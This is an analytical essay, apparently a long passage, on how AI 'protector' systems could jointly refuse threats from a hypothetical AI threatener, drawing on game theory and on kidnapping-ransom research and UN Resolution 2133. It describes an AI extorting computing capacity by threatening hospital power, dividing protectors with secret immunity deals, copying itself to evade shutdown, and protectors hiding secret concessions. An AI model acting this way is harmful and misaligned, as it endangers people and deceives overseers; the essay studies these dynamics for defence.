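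Real protectors would probably be somewhere between selfish and impartial. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their own streets, each fund gets 30,000 units. If both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000. But whatever the other does, a fund gains 10,000 units by moving its money from global warming to its own streets, so even a mild local preference is enough to undermine the important aim they share.

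Another of their examples shows how bad the result can be. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its own part, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent scores the quality of the whole service plus any bonus. The agent that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, both score 9. An agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 scores 10. The other agent then does better to drop to 5, and the two keep undercutting each other until both choose 0 and score 2. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

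A bonus of 4 is large when quality only goes up to 7, but the argument works for any bonus worth more than two steps of quality, however many steps there are. With 1,000 steps, the agents would agree almost entirely about what matters and would still end at the lowest quality. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the same game could describe two agents that are each perfectly aligned with a different part of humanity, where the two parts disagree slightly. This is close to the position of two protectors.

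If protectors could choose how firmly to refuse threats, each might make slightly more exceptions than the others to save the people it protects in a few more cases. The others would then match those exceptions and add more. But making more exceptions is an advantage only if the threatener can see only how firm the protectors are as a group. If it can tell which protector is least firm, making more exceptions than the others attracts threats.

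### Selling the deterrence that others produce

A free-rider waits for a threat, but the subscribers' protector could approach the fifth AI system before one is made. It could offer to let the system run on the subscribers' servers, out of the other protectors' sight, if the system promises never to threaten the subscribers. *On the optimal retaliation against terrorists* (Lee and Sandler, 1989) uses the term *paid riding* for this kind of deal, in which a government gives terrorists a safe haven in return for a pledge to attack elsewhere.

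Lee and Sandler's model has two identical countries, and when either retaliates against terrorists, both become safer. If they decided together, they would increase retaliation until the last unit cost as much as it was worth to both of them. A country acting alone stops sooner because it ignores the benefit to the other. A free-rider does nothing, and the other country's retaliation still protects both. A paid rider sells the terrorists safe haven, up to the point where the security it would lose by selling a little more is worth as much as the terrorists would pay. This undoes some of the first country's retaliation, and can even push the net total below zero if the haven is a good base for attacks. The first country then has little reason to continue, unless retaliation brings it enough benefit that the paid rider can't undo.

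In the four-protector example, a promise of immunity shifts the conceder's share of the later harm to the other three groups, which bear 4 each. The conceder then gains 8 from the concession, while everyone together still loses 4. Immunity also tempts protectors that would otherwise refuse out of self-interest. If a concession caused harm of 40, each group's share would be 10, and a selfish protector would refuse because 8 − 10 = −2. With immunity, it would gain 8 and concede, however large the harm to others.

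The firmer the other protectors are, the more a haven is worth to the threatener, so paid riding is likely to be most rewarding when shared refusal is working well. Lee and Sandler also argue that a country with a lot to gain from retaliating may gain even more from selling a haven. If so, even a protector with a strong interest in deterrence may undermine it.

Most of the real examples given of paid riding date from the 1980s, and several are only accusations. The Reagan administration accused the Greek government of going easy on Arab terrorists who agreed not to operate in Greece. South Africa and Mozambique each sheltered rebels who were fighting the other. In March 1984 they signed a pact to stop, but it broke down. These cases show that paid riding is plausible, but not how common it is.

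France, which observers suspected of accommodating Palestinian and Basque groups, learned that a group promising immunity may not keep its word. A group demanding the release of three prisoners carried out bombings there in February, March and September 1986, which Lee and Sandler treat as a broken pledge. An AI threatener would have a particular reason to break such promises. If all four protectors made concessions in return for immunity, the threatener would have nobody left to threaten, so each new deal makes the earlier promises less reliable. A protector that foresees this should concede little, though the first to make a deal may hope that the threatener will turn on the others.

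Secret deals can also damage trust among protectors that have kept their word. Lee and Sandler imagine three countries on a shared sea. Two clean it up, while the third secretly accepts payment to let foreign firms dump waste there. If it releases the waste slowly enough, the sea still gets cleaner and nobody notices. If someone does notice the new waste, the two countries cleaning up may suspect each other.

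### How a threatener can split refusers

The threatener can also try to undermine cooperation among protectors. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009), in *Divide and Conquer*, analyze how an outsider who would lose from others' cooperation can prevent it by sabotaging their communication, bribing them or penalizing them. They use two games. The first, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, resembles the position of protectors that consider only their own wards. The second is a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can safely catch something smaller alone. This is closer to the position of impartial protectors, whose refusal is worthwhile only if enough others refuse.

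The fifth AI system may only need to cut communication if the protectors are impartial. If it blocks the messages the protectors use to confirm that they are still refusing, it only has to raise each one's doubt about the others' refusal above 40%. A smaller demand lowers that threshold, to just over 20% for a token demand.

A protector that is certain the others will refuse still turns down a token demand, because conceding would be worth 10 − 12 = −2. To get it to concede, the threatener would have to give it something in return. For example, the threatener might take a tenth of the protector's computing capacity and give it money worth more than that capacity. Such a payment can be worthwhile for the threatener if it makes later protectors concede.

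Using the impartial protectors' table, the threatener could approach the four in order. It offers the first protector terms that are good enough to accept no matter what the others do. It offers the second terms that are good enough to accept given that the first has accepted, and so on. Suppose the later harm from a concession does not depend on the concession's size.

| Protector | Greatest harm that its concession could add | Terms that make conceding just worthwhile |
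| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 14 | Receives 4 |
| Second | 14 | Receives 4 |
| Third | 6 | Pays 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | Pays 8 |

The threatener collects 12, pays out 8 and keeps 4, and it now faces four conceders. If every protector had expected the others to give in, the threatener could have charged each of them 8 and collected 32. A shared expectation of refusal therefore saves the protectors 28, even though it does not stop the threatener.

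Chan (2025) proves in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that offers of this kind are the best available in a large class of games, if the party making them is sufficiently pessimistic about which stable outcome the others will settle on. Such a party tailors its offers because it can't count on the others to expect the worst of one another.

Protectors could defend themselves by rejecting any terms that the threatener does not offer to all of them. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied a rule that forbids one party to offer different terms to different people. The rule reduces the number of deals if people are more eager to deal when others do, and otherwise has little or no effect. By analogy, requiring equal terms would help impartial protectors, which on the whole are more willing to concede when others concede. The requirement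 would do little for protectors that count only their own wards, because they gain 5 from conceding regardless of what the others do.

Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can work when everyone sees them, but not when the offers are private and a person who receives a surprising one keeps the same beliefs about what others were offered. A threatener that wants one concession to lead to the next therefore has to let the other protectors know about it. A private promise of immunity can still tempt a protector that considers only its own wards, because the promise's value does not depend on what the other protectors believe.

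Lawsuits provide a similar case. *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, by Spier and Che, describes one defendant facing several plaintiffs when going to court has fixed costs. The defendant can divide the plaintiffs and get them to settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. The problem gets worse with more plaintiffs, and when the defendant makes its offers one after another. Protectors that shared the cost of tracking down a threatener might be vulnerable in the same way, since each one that made a private deal would leave the rest with a larger share of the cost.

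Repeated dealings may not solve the free-riding problem. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) studies leaders who take from some people and give others a share to buy their support. Its theoretical analysis suggests that repetition can be of limited help in deterring such leaders.

But splitting a group can also be unprofitable. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 2000) discusses firms that pay customers or suppliers not to deal with a rival. It concludes that such contracts normally cost more than they bring in, except under limited conditions. One condition is that a firm must reach a certain size to operate, so the payer does not need to sign up everybody. Shared refusal also needs a minimum number of protectors to work. In the earlier tipping-point model, random threats against 100 protectors become profitable once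 31 of them concede, so the threatener does not need concessions from the other 69.

### The weakest protector

So far the later harm has fallen evenly. Suppose instead that the coastal state's citizens would bear 9 of the 12 and each of the other three groups would bear 1. The state's protector would then refuse even if it were selfish, because conceding would leave its wards worse off by 1 (8 − 9 = −1). Each of the other protectors would gain 7 by conceding (8 − 1 = 7). The state would lose the most from a concession, but the decision may belong to a protector whose wards would bear little of the later harm.

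Chan's results suggest that a threatener would look for the protectors who gain least from deterrence. When agents share a public good, which benefits all of them whether or not they contribute, the best order is to approach first those who value it least, regardless of how much each agent's contribution matters. The fifth AI system would therefore begin with the protectors whose wards later threats would hurt least, even if those protectors' refusals deterred threats as much as the state's.

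"Weakest" can also mean the worst bargainer, and then the order may be different. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2017) models one party that negotiates in turn with a strong and a weak bargainer. The party often prefers to start with the weak one if each deal benefits the other bargainer, but generally does better to start with the strong one if each deal harms the other, as a concession does. The model has only two bargainers and no threats, so it is mainly a reason not to assume that a threatener will always start with the weakest bargainer.

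Impatience can also lead a protector to concede. Lee and Sandler argue that politicians near the end of their terms give too little weight to later costs, so they are attracted to deals with terrorists that stop attacks at once but cause trouble later. An AI protector could have the same bias if its owners judged it by this month's deaths. In the original example, even an impartial protector concedes if it gives later harm less than two thirds of the weight it gives present harm.

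Protectors may also disagree in good faith about how much harm a concession will do. Suppose that a concession prevents 8 units of harm, and that four patient, impartial protectors estimate the harm it will do at 7, 11, 14 and 16. Their average of 12 is correct, but the protector that estimates 7 will concede. A threatener that can approach them one by one needs only to find that protector. If it also wins over a second, for example with a payment, the other two may be right to follow, since each further concession now adds less harm than it prevents.

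## What kidnapping records show about concessions and later kidnappings

For protectors that disagree about how much harm a concession does, records of terrorist kidnappings offer the closest thing to a measurement. For decades, some governments have mostly refused to give kidnappers anything while others have often paid, and researchers have counted how many of each country's citizens were later kidnapped.

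### The evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated how many additional kidnappings followed when terrorists got something for their hostages. They used records from 1978 to 2013 and sorted countries into three cohorts:

- the United States and the United Kingdom, which publicly refuse to pay ransoms;
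- the rest of the European Union;
- ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland).

Eight of those ten countries are also in the European Union, so the cohorts overlap heavily. They also differ less in practice than in reputation. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, gives the share of cases in which kidnappers obtained a concession:

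| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers were slightly more likely to get concessions for American hostages than for hostages from the ten paying countries. Jenkins suggests that this reflects the Reagan administration's secret arms sales and other governments' concessions to free Americans. After 2001, kidnappers were only about twice as likely to get a concession for a hostage from the ten countries as for an American. The records therefore don't show what happens when kidnappers never get anything for a country's citizens.

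Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. In a Poisson model, the number of kidnappings in a month varies randomly around an underlying rate. If the rate is two a month, some months will have none and a few will have five. The rate can depend on factors such as whether terrorists have recently won a concession. A changepoint is a date when the whole pattern shifts, perhaps because a war has begun, and the model finds these dates from the data. Because the model is Bayesian, its results are ranges of more and less probable values.

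For 2001–2013, the researchers estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the cohort. If there would otherwise be two kidnappings a month, that increase would bring the number to between 3.3 and 3.7. For 1978–2013, the estimates were lower, between 26% and 57%. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a press release from the researchers' university (Horner, 2016), Sandler said that terrorists take roughly one more hostage for each one a government gets back by giving in.

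The press release also says that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that did not pay. The study instead estimated how concessions affected kidnappings within each cohort. Jenkins reports the 87% as the increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by mostly refusing concessions. For the cohorts that conceded more often, the increases were 80% for the European Union after 2006 and 72% for the ten paying countries after 2008.

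All of these estimates could be too high. When an armed group takes over a region, it can kidnap more people and hide them better, which strengthens its position in negotiations. Concessions and kidnappings would then rise together even if neither caused the other. A changepoint can account for a lasting shift of this kind but may miss one that lasts only a few months.

### Who bears the harm

Suppose France pays a ransom. If the kidnappers then take another French citizen, the harm falls on France. If they take a Swiss citizen, the harm spills over to another country. Brandt and colleagues' estimates can't separate these two cases, because France and Switzerland are in the same cohort. The estimates also relate each cohort's kidnappings only to concessions over that cohort's own hostages, so they would miss any effect of the French payment on kidnappings of Americans. The study is therefore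 evidence that concessions do harm, but it does not show how much of the harm falls on other countries.

To find out whether one country's concessions affect kidnappings of other countries' citizens, researchers would have to track those kidnappings after each concession while holding constant the concessions made by the victims' own countries. They would also have to record who made each concession, because it is often not the hostage's own government.

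Brazil is an example of both problems. In September 1969, urban guerrillas there kidnapped the American ambassador and demanded the release of 15 prisoners, which the Brazilian government granted. As Jenkins recounts, the guerrillas then took the Japanese consul general in São Paulo, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador, all within about 15 months. Brazil gave in each time, releasing 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss. This looks like a clear spillover from one government's concessions to other countries' diplomats, although nobody can know how many diplomats the guerrillas would have taken if Brazil had refused the first demand.

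When guerrillas began kidnapping people in Argentina, the government refused their demands, and the guerrillas turned to companies. They first demanded that companies distribute food to the poor, and later demanded cash. Ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could raise more than $1 million, an amount that took Uruguay's guerrillas about 30 bank robberies. Jenkins thinks the government's refusal may have diverted kidnappers to corporate executives instead of deterring them, much as the Mexican car thieves partly moved to other states.

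### The evidence that refusal deters

Jenkins had studied hostage cases for RAND since the 1970s, when his team found little connection between a government's policy on concessions and whether kidnappings continued. By the mid-1970s, kidnapping had declined in Brazil, which made concessions, in Uruguay, which refused them, and in Argentina. The most important factor seemed to be whether the authorities destroyed the groups responsible, which in these countries they often did by brutal means. His 2018 review again found little historical evidence that refusing concessions reduces kidnappings.

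Americans have also remained frequent victims despite their government's policy. Three databases give these numbers of people taken:

| Database | Period | American | British | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Terrorism Database, as Jenkins reports it | 1970–2016 | 356 | 149 | 143 |
| Combating Terrorism Center | 2001 to mid-2015 | 168 | 149 | 136 |
| New America | 2001–2016 | 225 | 137 | 143 |

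The second row comes from *Held Hostage* (2015), a report by the Combating Terrorism Center, a research center at the US military academy at West Point. The third comes from *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by New America, a US policy institute. Americans rank first in two of the databases. In the Combating Terrorism Center's database, they rank second to Turks, but only because the Islamic State seized 77 Turkish consulate workers and truck drivers in 2014.

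Sandler replies in Horner's press release that terrorists would always choose Americans most often for their publicity value, but "we'll be No. 1 plus if we concede to their demands." He may be right, since a country can be the most frequent target and still have fewer kidnappings than it would under another policy. But the totals can't confirm this, because they count only kidnappings under the policy the United States had.

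Kidnapping totals also can't be used to compare risk without knowing how many people were exposed to it. From 1970 to 2016, kidnappers took about 2.5 times as many Americans as French citizens. If there were more than 2.5 times as many Americans as French citizens in the dangerous places, the average American there was less likely to be kidnapped. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that counts of foreigners by nationality in a given area are largely unavailable.

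The small numbers also make it hard to detect a policy's effect. Jenkins counts an average of eight kidnappings of Americans a year. If a policy of refusal reduced the underlying rate from eight a year to six and nothing else changed, researchers would need about 14 years of data under each policy before the difference was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. In reality, the annual totals ranged from one to 19 as wars began and ended.

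### Whether kidnappers choose by nationality

If kidnappers prefer citizens of countries that pay, those countries bear more of the harm from their own concessions. The Combating Terrorism Center tested for this preference indirectly. It reasoned that if jihadist groups had learned whose citizens were most valuable, kidnappings of those citizens should have risen faster than kidnappings of Westerners in general, especially after 2010. It found no clear sign of this in the six countries with the most victims. France, which journalists have often accused of paying, had no discernible increase. New America also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

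Kidnappers may not know whom they have caught. In 2015, gunmen in Nigeria seized Santiago Lopez Mendez, an Argentine agricultural engineer. When he tried to explain where he was from, they confused "South America" with "American". Beatrice Stockly, a Swiss missionary, had lived in Timbuktu for several years when kidnappers took her in April 2012. Jihadists and Tuareg rebels had by then begun capturing territory in northern Mali.

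Some evidence suggests that a country's concessions do affect how often its citizens are kidnapped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Kidnapping Ransoms and Sahel* cites the journalist Rukmini Callimachi's count of 53 hostages that official branches of al-Qaeda took in five years. A third were French and only three were American. Similarly, in New America's database, only eight (6%) of the 130 Westerners taken by al-Qaeda and its affiliates were American, compared with 19% of Westerners taken by all groups. Al-Qaeda may have been choosier than other groups. But it was also active in former French colonies in North Africa, where Jenkins points out that Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

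These findings don't show that paying is harmless. Suppose that ransoms from a few European governments double the number of kidnappings, and that kidnappers take any foreigner they can catch. Kidnappings of Americans and of French citizens then both double, so a comparison of the two countries shows no difference. New America's result is therefore equally consistent with concessions having no effect and with concessions endangering everybody. The Combating Terrorism Center acknowledges the second possibility when it says that ransoms may encourage groups to expand kidnapping more broadly.

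French citizens are 136 of the 1,485 people in the Combating Terrorism Center's database, or about 9%. If a French ransom led to more kidnappings and the kidnappers ignored nationality, about nine in ten of the additional Western victims would come from other countries. France would bear a smaller share of the harm than the hospital protector in the earlier example, which bore a quarter.

*Held Hostage* and Brandt and colleagues' study could thus both be largely right, although Jenkins says that they contradict each other and that reconciling them would take more detailed analysis. They disagree most over whether refusal protects the refuser's own citizens in particular, since it can do so only if kidnappers know whose citizens they are taking. Good Authority describes a similar split in the wider literature, where several think-tank reports conclude that refusing does not deter hostage-taking,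 while the limited academic research suggests that conceding encourages it.

### What happens to the hostages

Nationality matters much more after capture. According to *Held Hostage*, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 32% of their British ones, compared with 12% of Western hostages who were not American. New America found that 81% of the hostages jihadist groups held from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom went free, compared with 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. Of 16 continental Europeans whom the Islamic State held in Syria, 14 went free, while all four Americans died.

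*Prisoners and Politics* (Loertscher and Milton, 2018) analyzed more than 1,000 hostages and also found that nationality affects who is released and who is killed, as do occupation and the type of kidnapping group. Refusal to make concessions probably does not fully explain the American deaths, since jihadists were especially hostile to the United States. But they were also hostile to France, and released far more of its citizens.

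France's experience suggests that changing from conceding to refusing is dangerous. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, the French government decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database, 12 came after that attempt, including Germaneau's. Some of the hostages died during rescues or in reprisal for them, so unpaid ransoms did not cause all the deaths. France also kept paying some ransoms. A protector that starts to refuse after years of conceding could likewise lose wards before threateners believe its new policy. If it keeps making exceptions, it could lose them without deterring threats.

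Refusers therefore pay a heavy and visible price, while any benefit is uncertain and may go mostly to others.

### Recent work on West Africa

Ransoms can also pay for other kinds of violence. Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga studied this in a 2025 article, which Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarizes. They compared two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM and the Islamic State affiliate ISGS. They looked at whether JNIM's attacks increased relative to ISGS's in the 90 days after JNIM received a ransom. Comparing the changes removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the season.

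After two ransom payments, JNIM's attacks became more frequent or more intense. Evidence of this kind would support the funding argument, because such attacks can harm people who have no connection with whoever paid. But two payments are a very small sample, and JNIM may have had other new income at the time.

In *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry*, Walther and Laskaris examined nearly 58,000 violent events in 17 West African countries from 2000 to mid-2024. Until the end of the 2010s, most victims of kidnapping for ransom were Westerners. European countries paid an estimated $125 million to al-Qaeda and its affiliates in the region between 2008 and 2014, which helped the groups buy arms, recruit fighters and make alliances with local leaders. After foreigners left the region, jihadist groups turned to local people. Abductions and forced disappearances have increased twentyfold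 since JNIM formed in 2017.

If those ransoms helped build the groups that now abduct villagers, the people harmed most were not the responsibility of any government that paid. Walther and Laskaris treat the connection as obvious, but their counts don't show how large the groups would have become without the money. Databases that include only Westerners, such as New America's, omit this harm.

### Gaps in the records

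Governments that pay usually deny it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some have listed ransoms in their budgets as development aid. Davis and Wilner (2022), in *Paying terrorist ransoms*, reviewed 20 countries and found large differences between what governments said in public and what they did in private. Their three detailed case studies showed no consistent relationship between ransoms and later terrorist attacks. When researchers record a secret payment as a refusal, they count any kidnappings it encouraged as following a refusal, which makes conceding look less harmful than it is.

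Many kidnappings are missing from the databases. The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) reports that the Global Terrorism Database lists 325 kidnappings by the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, while detailed Colombian records show more than 30 times as many. Counts of American victims since 2001 also differ, with 84 in Horner's press release and 225 in New America's database, which includes hostages of pirates. Welsh (2023), in *Terrorist Hostage-Taking in Civil War*, found that 82.3% of hostage-taking attacks in civil wars involve local civilians, so studies of foreign hostages cover a small and unusual part of the problem.

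Some kidnappers also have motives that refusing concessions does not remove. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* points out that in a vast number of kidnappings, no demand ever follows. According to the University of Wollongong's *Four Myths About Ransoms*, the Islamic State reportedly asked for €100 million for the American journalist James Foley, about 50 times what it had received for other hostages. The article concludes that the group did not expect payment and valued him more as the victim in a propaganda video. Including such cases makes refusal look less effective than it is against kidnappers who only want money.

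American policy is also a poor test of refusal because the United States has never tried to stop everyone from paying. It has allowed families, companies and other governments to make deals for American hostages. A kidnapper who knew that the U.S. government would refuse could still hope for money from the hostage's employer.

### From kidnappers to AI threateners

An AI threatener would probably know much more about its targets than the gunmen in Nigeria did. Before interfering with a hospital's power supply, it could find out which protector guards the patients and how that protector had responded to earlier threats. It could then choose victims based on their protectors' policies, which human kidnappers seem to do only sometimes. Refusing would therefore protect a protector's own wards better than it seems to have protected Americans. The weak evidence that kidnappers select victims by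 nationality is a poor reason to expect AI threateners to be equally indiscriminate.

Some threats would still be opportunistic, though. If the fifth AI system discovers a flaw in software that controls power in thousands of buildings, it may threaten whoever uses that software, much as kidnappers take whoever happens to be on the road.

A threatener's motives could make refusal more or less effective than it is against terrorists. A threatener that only wants computing capacity gains nothing from killing patients unless the deaths frighten other protectors, so refusal may deter it better. One that wants to discredit a protector, or wants the protector's wards dead, would resemble the Islamic State in Foley's case and might make demands that it expects the protector to refuse.

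Jenkins's conclusion that catching kidnappers reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions is harder to apply to AI threateners. Police can imprison a kidnapper, but an AI threatener might keep copies of itself on many machines, and the protectors might never learn who controls it. If they could find the threatener and shut it down, that might protect the humans in their care more than refusing its threats would.

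Brandt and colleagues' percentages should not be applied to AI systems, because they describe particular groups over a few decades. Protectors could produce better figures if each recorded every threat it received, what was demanded and how it responded. Threats to software might also be far more frequent than kidnappings of Americans, in which case protectors would not have to wait 14 years to see a difference. But a protector that had promised to refuse and then secretly conceded would have the same reason as a government to keep the concession out of the record.

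## Security Council Resolution 2133 and how states have kept to it

A government that refuses ransoms faces the same problem as a protector that refuses threats, because other governments can keep kidnapping profitable by paying. In January 2014, the UN Security Council tried to make refusal a shared policy by adopting Resolution 2133, its first resolution devoted to kidnapping for ransom by terrorists. Some of the Council's decisions bind every country in the United Nations.

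### How the resolution came about

In April 2012, Algeria and the United States organized a conference in Algiers for the Global Counterterrorism Forum, a group of governments that cooperate against terrorism. The forum's *Algiers Memorandum on Good Practices* lists 15 voluntary measures for states, such as warning travelers, training police to trace ransom money and talking to companies that insure against kidnapping. It recommends denying terrorists the benefits of ransom while seeking the hostages' safe release, but does not specify what a government should do if it can achieve only one of these.

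In a joint statement at their June 2013 summit, the leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, unequivocally rejected paying ransoms to terrorists and proposed further Security Council resolutions (UK government, *The threat posed by kidnapping for ransom by terrorists*, 2013). Half of the eight (Canada, France, Germany and Italy) were among the ten countries that Brandt and colleagues classed as reportedly paying ransoms.

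Britain circulated a draft resolution that December. *Adoption of a Resolution on Terrorist Kidnapping for Ransom* (2014), by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, describes the negotiations. Three rounds of talks that month ended without agreement. Some elected members thought Britain was moving too fast. Paying a ransom was apparently not a crime in their countries, and they did not want the Council to connect ordinary criminal kidnapping there with terrorism. Britain waited until new members joined the Council on 1 January, and the next three rounds went more smoothly. Members also argued over how much weight to give hostages' lives. Some wanted "full" consideration and one permanent member wanted "due", so they compromised on "careful".

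Britain told the other members that al-Qaeda affiliates and other Islamist extremist groups had collected more than $70 million in ransoms for foreigners in three years, an average of $2.5 million per hostage. By the day of the vote, the UK government's *UK welcomes UN resolution on terrorist kidnap for ransom* (2014) put the total at at least $105 million in three and a half years. The gap between the two figures suggests that both are rough.

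The Council voted on 27 January 2014, in a meeting that took ten minutes. According to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2014), nine members, including France, sponsored the text, and all 15 voted for it.

Only Argentina's representative made a statement. He said that governments should consider the circumstances of each kidnapping and put hostages' lives first. He pointed out that the 1979 international convention against hostage-taking provides for seizing kidnappers' proceeds but does not necessarily penalize paying a ransom. In his view, the resolution created no new legal obligations and was valuable as a symbol of agreement to start a discussion, which belonged in the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Since nearly every terrorist kidnapping puts a life at risk, Argentina's position would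 allow an exception in almost any case.

### What the resolution requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2133* (2014) combines existing duties with new requests. The duties come from Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Paragraphs | Content | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 5 | Prevent the financing of terrorism, give terrorists no active or passive support, forbid people in the country to make funds available to them, and help other states' criminal investigations | Binding duties from Resolution 1373 |
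| 3 | Prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions, and secure the safe release of hostages | Request |
| 4, 10 and 11 | Cooperate during kidnappings, encourage companies to respond without paying, and work with UN counter-terrorism bodies | Request |
| 6, 8, 9 and 12 | Hold more expert discussions and a special meeting, make use of the Algiers Memorandum, and share information among UN bodies | Request |
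| 7 | Ransoms pay for recruitment and attacks, and encourage more kidnappings | Observation |

Paragraph 13 only keeps the subject on the Council's agenda.

The two requests in paragraph 3 conflict when kidnappers will release a hostage only in return for a concession. A government that pays can then claim to have honored the request for safe release, and one that refuses can claim to have honored the other request.

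The resolution's binding paragraphs do not mention ransoms. On a plain reading, they cover cash paid to a terrorist group, because the payment makes funds available to terrorists. It is less clear whether they cover a release of prisoners, which provides no funds and would be covered only if it counted as "support".

Resolution 1904 of 2009, which the G8 statement cites, already bound states to prevent ransom payments to anyone on the UN's al-Qaeda sanctions list. Governments that paid listed groups after 2009 were therefore breaking a binding rule, which Resolution 2133 repeated only in its preamble.

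The Council restated this rule more forcefully in Resolution 2161 on 17 June 2014. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Two Resolutions, Extending Mandates of Groups Monitoring Sanctions Regimes* (2014) gives the text. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures. It required all states to freeze the money of listed groups and to stop anyone in their territory from making funds available to them. It confirmed that this applies to ransoms "regardless of how or by whom the ransom is paid", so a government cannot excuse a payment by saying a company or family made it. A companion resolution, 2160, did the same for the Taliban.

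Resolution 2161 is stricter than Resolution 2133 but narrower. Its ransom rule covers only money and other economic resources that go to listed groups. A government that trades prisoners for hostages acts against the request in Resolution 2133 but does not break the ransom rule in Resolution 2161. Protectors that agreed only to ban payments would leave a similar gap, because a threatener could instead ask for access to a system, which might be worth more to it than money.

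### Payments and denials

Most of what is publicly known about European ransom payments concerns the years before the resolution. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, found that al-Qaeda and its direct affiliates had received $66 million from kidnappings in 2013. Ransoms cited by the US Treasury totaled about $165 million since 2008. The investigation appeared in July 2014, six months after the resolution, so readers can easily mistake it for evidence that governments broke their new pledge.

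The investigation traced the practice to 2003, when militants in the Sahara were holding 32 European hostages. A German official flew to Mali with €5 million in three suitcases and met the president. The money, which Germany had budgeted as humanitarian aid, then went north by truck to the kidnappers. A European ambassador recalled that the Americans kept telling his colleagues not to pay. He said his colleagues replied that they did not want to pay but could not lose their people.

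The foreign ministries of Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland denied paying terrorists. But according to Rappler, a former senior French intelligence official had claimed in 2013 that governments and companies pay in almost every case, whether with money, prisoners or weapons.

One government's concession can benefit others. In October 2020, jihadists in Mali released a French aid worker, two Italians and a leading Malian opposition politician. According to DW's *Mali* (2020), this was apparently in return for nearly 200 jihadists held by the Malian government. If so, Mali made the kind of political concession that paragraph 3 asks states to prevent, and France, which had sponsored the resolution, got its citizen back.

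### The Emirati ransom in Mali

On 26 September 2025, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM kidnapped a member of the United Arab Emirates' royal family and two other foreigners near Bamako, the capital of Mali. It freed them about a month later. Reuters' *Deal reached to free UAE hostages in Mali, sources say* (2025) reported a ransom of roughly $50 million, which three sources said the UAE was to pay.

Other accounts differ on the terms. AFP's *Royal ransoms, a top money-maker for Mali's jihadist kidnappers* (2025) put the ransom at $50 million or more, on top of over $700,000 for proof that the hostages were alive, but said nobody knew who had paid. A Malian security source told AFP that JNIM also got back about 30 prisoners. According to the analysis firm RANE, the magazine Jeune Afrique reported that the UAE had also delivered several tons of weapons and ammunition. ADF Magazine's *JNIM Targets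 Wealthy Foreigners for Ransoms* (2025) put the ransom lower, at more than $20 million.

UN experts have since confirmed the higher figure. David Lewis reported for Reuters in August 2026 on a document by the Monitoring Team, a group of experts who track al-Qaeda and the Islamic State for the Security Council. According to the document, JNIM received about $50 million in 2025 for one hostage. Most of the money went to JNIM's units in the Sahel, but some reached al-Qaeda's central leadership and its branch in Yemen. The experts do not explain how they traced the money. Security sources say ransoms for foreigners in the region are generally between $4 million and $6 million.

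The experts named neither the hostage nor the payer. Three regional sources told Reuters the UAE had paid. An Emirati official did not address the specifics of the case but said the country was working to cut off extremists' funding. JNIM is on the UN sanctions list, so the rule against ransoms applies no matter who paid.

Within about two weeks of the hostages' release, kidnappers in western Mali took five Indians who worked for an electricity company and at least one Egyptian. Gulf Today's *Al Qaeda affiliate kidnaps three Egyptians in Mali* (2025) counted three Egyptians. Separately, six Chinese workers were reportedly kidnapped on 27 November, according to the BBC's *Kidnapping of foreigners soars in Africa’s lawless Sahel region*. That makes at least 12 foreigners kidnapped in one month, compared with an average of fewer than four a month from May to October.

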